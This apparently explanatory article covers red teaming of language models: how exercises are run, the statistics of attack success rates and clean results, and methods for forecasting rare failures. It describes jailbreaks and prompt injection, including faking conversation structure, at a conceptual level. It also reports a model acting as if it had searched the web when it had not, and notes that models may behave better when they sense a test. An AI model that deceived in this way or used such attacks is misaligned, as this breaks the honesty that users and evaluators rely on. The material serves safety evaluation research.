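# Red teaming as a safety test for AI models: what it misses and how to widen its coverage of hazards

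## What red teaming is and how an exercise is run

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs or situations in which an AI system fails or causes harm. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do it shortly before a release. Contractors and academics do it too. The testers act as attackers, or as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and record what goes wrong so that someone can fix it. The model they test is called the target model.

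The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colours from that game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams to guard against groupthink. Much of their work was questioning the assumptions behind plans.

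In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as intruders against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do much the same. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, date Microsoft's AI red team to 2018, when it looked mainly for conventional security holes. The wider AI field picked up the term after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition leaves open what to test, who should do it and what happens to the results. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six public exercises and found that they differed on nearly all of these points.

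### One exercise in four steps

There is nonetheless a common workflow. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and drew four steps from their accounts: hypothesising a risk, designing tests, attacking the model and scoring the results, and proposing fixes. Not every organisation goes through all four.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a general chatbot that has some legal knowledge and is open to anyone. The team begins with a threat model, which describes the system, its users, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. In this example, the users have no legal training and the chatbot might give them false legal advice. Someone who acts on it could face a fine, or a court sanction for relying on false information.

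It is fairly common for a model to produce harmful output when no one is acting maliciously. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore play benign users as well as attackers, and they think the same harmful output is probably worse when a user meets it by accident. They also advise starting from a harm and working backwards to the ways it could come about. According to Ren and colleagues, academics tend to get their first idea of what might go wrong from the literature or their own expertise, while company testers pick up hints from developers, talk to clients or follow a manager's checklist.

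The testers then have to turn the suspicion into questions for the chatbot. A tester might pose as a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit and ask how long she has to sue. The tester can rephrase the question, change the country she lives in, or mention halfway through that the hearing is tomorrow. Before testing starts, the team also has to decide which version of the chatbot to test, how much time the testers get and what counts as a failure.

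A taxonomy, or list of categories and subcategories, helps the team decide which questions to write. For the chatbot, the categories might include tenancy, employment and immigration. Coverage is the share of the list that the test exercises. If the list has ten areas of law and the questions touch four, coverage is 40 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the list omits an area, such as wills. The team can also measure coverage of types of attack, or of conditions such as language and length of conversation, and a test can have high coverage of one list and low coverage of another.

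During the attack, a judge decides whether each response counts as harmful. The judge may be a person or another model. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge scores as having produced the harmful result. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i I(Q_i)$$

where $D$ is the set of test questions, $Q_i$ is one of them, and $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. If 14 questions out of 200 draw false advice from the chatbot, the rate is 7 per cent.

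Determining $I$ is harder than the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues point out that some studies look for stock phrases of apology, while others ask a language model to judge the response. If the legal chatbot says "I am sorry, I am not a lawyer" and then gives the wrong deadline, a phrase-matching judge scores the response as safe. It would also score a correct and useful answer as a successful attack, because the apology is missing. The same transcripts can therefore yield quite different rates depending on the judging method.

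Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges are good enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields like medicine or cybersecurity, where the team turns to human experts. Law is presumably another such field. Yet when CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, more than half of the tools that could run tests used AI judges, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

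Results also depend on chance, because a language model normally samples its replies. The tenant's question can get a correct answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. The harm rate is the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a response that the judge scores as harmful, and one trial is too few to estimate it well. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

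A red-teaming exercise sometimes produces a clean result, meaning that no harmful response appeared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources. One safeguard is a positive control, a model that is known to have the fault. For example, the team could run its questions on a version of the chatbot that developers had deliberately trained to invent deadlines. If the questions don't reveal the fault there, a clean result on the real chatbot is weak evidence that the fault is absent.

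The last step is to fix the failures. CSET suggests that the chatbot could refuse to give legal advice and point to reputable legal sources. Who designs the fix depends on the organisation. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves fixes to product teams, whereas many of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had to propose solutions. Somebody should then test the chatbot again, because a fix can cause new failures, such as refusing to explain what a deposit is. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles", and used them on Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

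### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, such as two hundred legal questions with an answer key, that is run and scored the same way on every model. Unlike a red team's free exploration, it allows a fair comparison between this year's chatbot and last year's, or between two companies' products. But it measures only the kinds of harm its makers already had in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, since what a red team discovers can go into the next benchmark. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes, automated red teaming has blurred the line between them, and a red team that saves its best questions and reruns them unchanged on every new model is in effect benchmarking.

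A second distinction, which causes more confusion, is between testing what a model can do and testing whether its safeguards hold. Refusals get in the way of the first kind of test, so developers sometimes give experts a version of the model without guardrails. With the legal chatbot, the team might test whether such a version can draft a persuasive but false court filing. A stricter test measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine and a book of templates.

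For the second purpose, the team needs the safeguards switched on, and it looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain, such as law, which makes it a much bigger problem than a jailbreak that gets a single answer about deposits.

Neither test can replace the other. A chatbot that refuses every legal question may still be able to write the false filing, while one with weak safeguards may lack the legal knowledge to do much harm. Bengio and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards, often using red teaming. These frameworks concentrate on a few hazard domains, which are fields of possible harm with their own expert knowledge, such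 as biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Chemistry is a difficult domain to test.

### People and software as attackers

Anyone can red team a model by hand, typing questions and following up on odd answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated red teaming as usually having three parts: an attack model that writes the inputs in place of a person, the target model, and a judge model that scores the replies. Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for both approaches. The models they used are long out of date, but the difficulties they reported are still relevant.

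In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used language models to look for failures that human testers might overlook. They cited as a warning Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets. In their test, one model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 replies to half a million questions, or 3.7 per cent.

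They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. A penalty kept its writing close to how it wrote before this training. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40 per cent of questions succeeded, and 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The search had become much narrower because the attacker had settled on a single pattern that worked. The attack success rate alone would not have revealed this, since it had improved tenfold. Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to manual testing and did not promise that it would find every oversight.

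For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead hired 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures or none. The workers had loose instructions to hold a conversation on one topic and get the assistant to say something bad. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' own judgement.

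Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other versions showed no such trend. At every size, the models that generated sixteen candidate replies and showed only the least harmful were the hardest to attack, though they tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

The exercise was narrower than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise anyone had. Feffer and colleagues add that crowdworkers short of time kept returning to topics where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder topics may have gone untested. Automated testing also depended on people. The model that judged replies for Perez and colleagues was trained to recognise offensive replies using earlier conversations in which paid people attacked chatbots, so it could miss whatever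 those people had not thought of.

Red teaming has since become much more automated. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent from the vendor Dreadnode. A person still has to state the objective, but can do so in plain language, and the agent then writes the test program, runs it and collects the results.

### Three charges

In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) accept that red teaming and similar tests are valuable for finding weaknesses, but criticize them on three grounds. The tests are "inherently reactive" because they reveal failures only after developers have trained or deployed a model, and do not build safety into its architecture. They are also "often unsystematic", and they rely on "human-curated test cases", which may leave some risks untested, especially in a field as complicated as chemistry.

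These claims differ in strength. The first is about red teaming in general, the second about much of it, and the third about something that may happen. The first also doesn't distinguish between finding a problem after training but before release and finding it after release. If testers find the false deadline before release, the developer has more work to do, but if they find it later, a tenant may already have missed her court hearing.

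Each of these criticisms can also apply without the others. A company could test all ten areas of law, in every language it supports, a month after launch, which would be systematic but late. Or a team could ask how the chatbot should handle deadlines before any training, yet never consider immigration, which would be early but patchy. A team can also cover every cell of a careful grid with hand-picked cases, or use software to write thousands of questions that all centre on one word.

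The criticism that red teaming happens too late applies more to how it is usually practised than to the method itself. Ren and colleagues found that testing often happens after a product is complete and just before its release. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a departure from the original purpose of red teaming, and would start before a model exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI. Even a late test can help improve the next model. Anthropic, for example, used its crowdworkers' choices between replies to train safer versions.

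A red team can adapt its tests to the system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues count as a key advantage over benchmarks. A tester who notices the chatbot inventing a statute in a tenancy case can immediately check whether it does the same in employment law, while a benchmark continues through a fixed list of questions. The drawback is that two teams that follow different leads will test different things. Bengio and colleagues report that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what an exercise finds.

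## Calculation: what a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a team puts 520 questions to the legal chatbot, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Even if the team gets no harmful reply, the harm rate may still be above zero. Doctors have the same problem with a treatment that has not yet caused a complication, and engineers with a component that has not yet failed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews how statisticians in such fields deal with it. They report the highest risk that is consistent with the results so far.

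### How often an unsafe model passes

If the harm rate is $p$, one question gets a harmless reply with probability $1-p$. If the questions are also independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next, the probability that all $n$ replies are harmless is

$$P(\text{clean result}) = (1-p)^n$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails on average once in 1,000 questions has a 59.4 per cent chance of answering 520 of them without a failure. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent would take 2,995 questions. For a model that fails once in 100, 299 are enough. The table gives the chance, in per cent, of seeing no failures for a range of harm rates and test sizes.

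| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. The team looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance, by setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

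$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 clean replies the exact figure is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the chatbot's rate is below 0.57 per cent is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test. The bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the allowed error between its two ends. At 95 per cent confidence, that would put the upper end at 0.71 per cent.

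Besides independence, both figures assume that the judge catches every harmful reply and that the test questions are a fair sample of the questions the claim is about. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the bound on the true rate doubles, to about 1.15 per cent. For the sampling assumption, Kaur gives an extreme case in which the harmful questions make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of real use, so a test with no failures puts no limit on harm in use. A mismatch between test and use is a real concern, because Kaur also found that benchmark prompts differ measurably from ordinary ones.

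Even a small harm rate may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model that receives a million queries a day and has a failure rate of one in a million will produce a harmful output about once a day. By the rule of three, a team would need about three million trials with no failures to rule out a higher rate.

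### How far a clean result should change a belief

Suppose the old version of the chatbot fails once in 1,000 questions, and the developer believes that the new version fails half as often. The team runs 520 questions on the new version and sees no failure. Has the developer been proved right? Kaur answers such questions with a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the model is the riskier one by its probability if the model is the safer one:

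$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^n$$

Here $p_u$ is the riskier rate and $r$ is the safer rate divided by the riskier one, which in this case is one half. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For the chatbot the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of no improvement at about 44 per cent. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would lower that probability to about 7 per cent. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a rare harm would probably not have shown up anyway.

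To reach a chosen ratio $\tau$, the team needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

clean trials. Kaur derives $\tau$ from the costs of being wrong. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should want a ratio of 1 in 100. That takes 915 prompts if the riskier rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

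At some point the money runs out. If $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent trials that anyone can afford, then solving for the rate gives a boundary:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

For harms rarer than $p_{\min}$, no affordable benchmark can provide the required evidence by finding no failures. With 100,000 prompts, and requiring only that the odds fall by half, $p_{\min}$ is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological harm is rarer than that, since nobody has good figures for those rates.

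The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and automated testing may well raise it. But a budget ten times larger moves the boundary only by a factor of ten. A stricter judge can also bring a harm within range by counting borderline replies that a lenient judge would let through, but the test then measures a more common and presumably milder event.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that turns up exactly one failure. The two are equally strong evidence at a rate of about

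$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$. Below this rate the single failure counts for more, and above it the clean result does. The second half of that is easy to misread, because at high rates one failure is itself reassuring. A model that fails once in 100 questions should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure suggests that the model is better than that. The table converts Kaur's figures into changes in the odds.

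| Riskier rate | No failures in 520 | Exactly one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards the safer model | 6.8 times towards the safer model |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards the safer model | 1.8 times towards the safer model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards the safer model | 1.5 times towards the riskier model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards the safer model | 1.95 times towards the riskier model |

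The switch happens at twice $p^{\times}$, where one failure is no evidence at all. So a clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only in a narrow band of rates, between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000 for a test of this size.

All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can produce some output at all, such as a working forgery of a court order, one reproduced example is almost conclusive, while a test with no failures provides very little evidence that it can't.

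### Similar prompts and repeated replies

Few test sets consist of independent questions. Their makers often write a modest number of templates and fill each one in many ways. If the chatbot handles one wording of the tenant's question well, it will probably handle the next wording well too, so the second wording adds less information than a new question would. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

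where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a family go together. If $\rho$ is 0 every prompt counts in full, and if it is 1 each family counts as a single prompt. Take 520 questions in families of ten with a $\rho$ of only 0.1. The effective number is about 274. In families of 25 it is about 153, and the rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2 per cent instead of 0.57. Kaur treats this as an approximation, since the correction was meant for variances, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. Both approaches agree that clustering makes a clean result more likely for an unsafe model.

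There is good evidence that failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. On one problem, about 82 per cent of the errors made by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. A test set without 2/7 would have missed most of the errors, however many other fractions it contained. These are arithmetic errors rather than harmful replies, but nothing suggests that harms are spread more evenly.

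Prompts that look alike can also differ widely in how likely they are to get a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery, and found that rewording could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A team therefore can't guess $\rho$ from how similar its prompts look. It also can't estimate $\rho$ from a test in which every reply is harmless, because there is no variation to measure, so the estimate has to come from a model that sometimes fails.

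A harmful request that fails once may succeed when it is repeated. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, 1.6 per cent of the requests succeeded. With 10,000 sampled replies to each request, 74 per cent succeeded at least once. Most of the requests that looked safe on one try therefore had a low but nonzero harm rate.

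So a test report has to state what it counts. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. Users receive replies, and readers can't work out the harm rate per reply from the published figures.

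### Attackers who adapt

So far the test has been a fixed list of questions. Kaur extends the calculation to testers who adapt, such as a lawyer who follows up on the chatbot's odd answers, by replacing the harm rates with two others. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one run of the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptably safe one. After $n$ runs without a finding, the likelihood ratio is

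$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose the lawyer breaks nine in ten unsafe chatbots but only one in ten safe ones. If she fails to break the new chatbot, that one result cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose she also breaks nine safe chatbots out of ten, perhaps because the judge counts any small error as harmful. Her attack success rate is as high as before, but the ratio is 1, so her failure to break the new chatbot is no evidence either way about its safety. If she breaks safe ones 85 per cent of the time, five failed attempts in a row are still weaker evidence of safety than the one failed attempt in the first case. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them, but they show why an attack success rate, which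 reports $q_1$ at best, can't establish how much a test is worth.

In this formula, $n$ is the number of campaigns. If the lawyer sends a hundred messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, she has run one trial. If she has misunderstood how the chatbot handles deadlines, all hundred messages may share the mistake. A second trial has to start again with another lawyer, or another random seed for an automated attacker, and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

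The team also has to estimate $q_1$, which requires a positive control, a chatbot known to have the fault. A few runs are not enough. If the lawyers find the planted fault in three campaigns out of three, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a lower bound on $q_1$ of just 37 per cent. With $q_0$ at 10 per cent, the team could then be sure only that one clean campaign on the real chatbot cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of at least 1.4, not nine.

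Estimating $q_0$ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. If no such model exists, an upper bound on $q_0$ gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. The control must also resemble the target. If the target behaves better when a situation looks like a test and the control does not, the measured $q_1$ will be too high.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

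Developers often use red teaming to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes more data than bounding the harm rate of a single model. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance is 22.6 per cent with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7 per cent with the 400 in HarmBench, another public set. It is 59.3 per cent with the largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined, which has 2,100 items. These figures depend only on the size of each set and the assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the sets by quality. One of the eight sets measures excessive refusal instead of harm.

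More prompts don't help if the two rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for a fair comparison: the quantities being estimated must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and the rates must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). Red teamers have made comparisons much like setting two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another, which no medical researcher would do.

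The paper's main example is an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. One method scored 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent. The first method drew 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. Even if each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98 per cent of the time, since $1-0.99^{392} = 0.98$.

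The researchers then sent 160 plain requests, without jailbreaks, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies more random. Of these requests, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best jailbreak scored 88 per cent and most of the others scored below 60. The judges were not identical, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it beats repeating the plain request. Where testers made different numbers of attempts, a statistical model may help. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model of success on single attempts to estimate the success rate at $N$ attempts.

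Even rates that are comparable in principle can be wrong if some of the test requests are not harmful, as was the case with those 160. Among the ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, the researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

Judges cause a less obvious error. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

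$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Take two models that both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. On one model it flags 90 per cent of the harmful replies and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, and on the other 76 and 16 per cent. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent, although the models are equally safe. Something like this has happened. Testers found that Claude 2.1 had a harmless way of responding that their judges often scored as harmful, which was rare with other models. The paper therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model and each attack method.

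None of this applies to red teaming that only aims to find examples of failure. A transcript in which the chatbot invents a deadline is useful whatever the success rate was.

### Attack types that nobody tried

Even a valid rate covers only the attacks in the test. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, set out why leaving some out makes a system look stronger. Their subject is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so they define robustness by the worst case. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands a determined attacker who uses only techniques of class $c$. If $C$ is the full list of classes and $S$ is the part that the team tested, then

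$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

Adding a class of attack to the test can lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If an agent withstands 90 per cent of attacks by translation and 80 per cent by impersonation, its score is 80 per cent. If it would withstand only 40 per cent of attacks by fake formatting, but nobody tried those, its true score is half the reported one. The reported score is correct only if the team happened to include the class the agent resists least.

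This holds for any list, provided the team attacks each class as hard as it can and reports the result for the worst one. It gives the direction of the error but not its size. Most attack success rates are in effect averages over classes, and leaving out a class can raise or lower an average.

Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash which suggest that the error can be large. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, a way of faking the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36 per cent. The general attacker could also use that technique, so it evidently didn't explore it fully. A team that wants to cover several classes of attack may have to assign them one by one.

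Spreading the same number of prompts over more classes loosens the bound for each class. If a team divides 520 prompts evenly among six classes and finds no failures, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3.4 per cent in each class, compared with 0.57 per cent for the whole set. To be 95 per cent confident in all six bounds at once, the team would have to loosen them further.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

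A yes-or-no count doesn't record how close a chatbot came to failing, so one that comes within a word of inventing a deadline gets the same score as one that was never close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information, and their method is the most serious challenge to the limits above. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful output. Two queries may both get a refusal on every try, even though the probability is one in a million for the first and one in ten thousand for the second.

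The forecast uses the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of drawing a harmful reply and the worst in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line stays straight it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A team could therefore expect harmful replies after release even if it saw none in the test.

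Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some must have missed badly. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution. To save computing, most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

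This gets around Kaur's theorems without contradicting them, since they concern counts, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the straight line is wrong for several common distributions, including the normal. It also identifies a worse problem. If some kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the line describes only the other tasks, and the forecast may be far too low. With the chatbot, a line fitted to tenancy questions would not forecast failures on asylum claims. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to checking how well the assumed tail fits and whether the answer changes with the cut-off.

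Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the mix of queries stays the same after release and users don't adapt to the model, but attackers do adapt. Their forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while forecasts for a popular chatbot may need to reach six.

Later work replaces some of these assumptions with others. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more likely ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those a very long reply, and one in ten of those an endless one, then the probability of an endless reply is 1 in 1,000. At each stage the software searches near the prompts that got furthest, so it doesn't rely on finding the rare event by chance. They needed as few as 200 evaluations per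 estimate and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals.

If the probability of passing each stage is one in ten, reaching a one-in-a-million event takes six stages, not millions of trials. Kaur states that adaptive testing would move the boundary if the effort it required grew more slowly than $1/p$, and this staged method looks like a candidate. So far, Eshra and colleagues have measured only overlong and repetitive replies. Length and repetition come in degrees, but it is less clear what would count as halfway to a false court deadline. The team built its prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and warns that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

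Angell and colleagues alter the target model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then sample replies from this unsafe version. To estimate the original model's failure rate, they divide each harmful reply's count by how many times more likely the alteration made it, so a reply that became a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every reply that the original can, but the method requires the model's weights and a reliable judge of which replies are harmful.

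They also used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But the test was easy because they split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" query closely resembled one in the data they started from.

Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for their maths problems, because their software learned which inputs tend to cause errors and concentrated on those. But the software learns only from errors it has found, so a round with no errors doesn't change how it chooses inputs. Kim and colleagues also left out the pairs of model and problem where errors were too rare to measure, which are the cases that resemble a test with no failures.

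*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in very small models where the estimates could be checked. Some methods found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Others tended to overestimate, which may be preferable if missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm.

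Nazeri and colleagues describe a method that can prove some risk exists. For a single prompt, it explores part of the tree of possible replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true harm rate, even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful replies. The method needs access to the model's internals and a judge that can score unfinished replies. It can't show that a model is safe, because any share of the unexplored branches could be harmful.

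Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, work on the mix of queries instead. At OpenAI they took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. Both figures cover only the categories where both methods could be used. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

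Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. The difference arose mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

Using real conversations makes the sample more representative, but the formula for a clean result still applies because the method still counts failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that would not reveal a failure that depends on a tool or ability the older model lacked.

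## Audits of test sets: which hazards and attacks are missing

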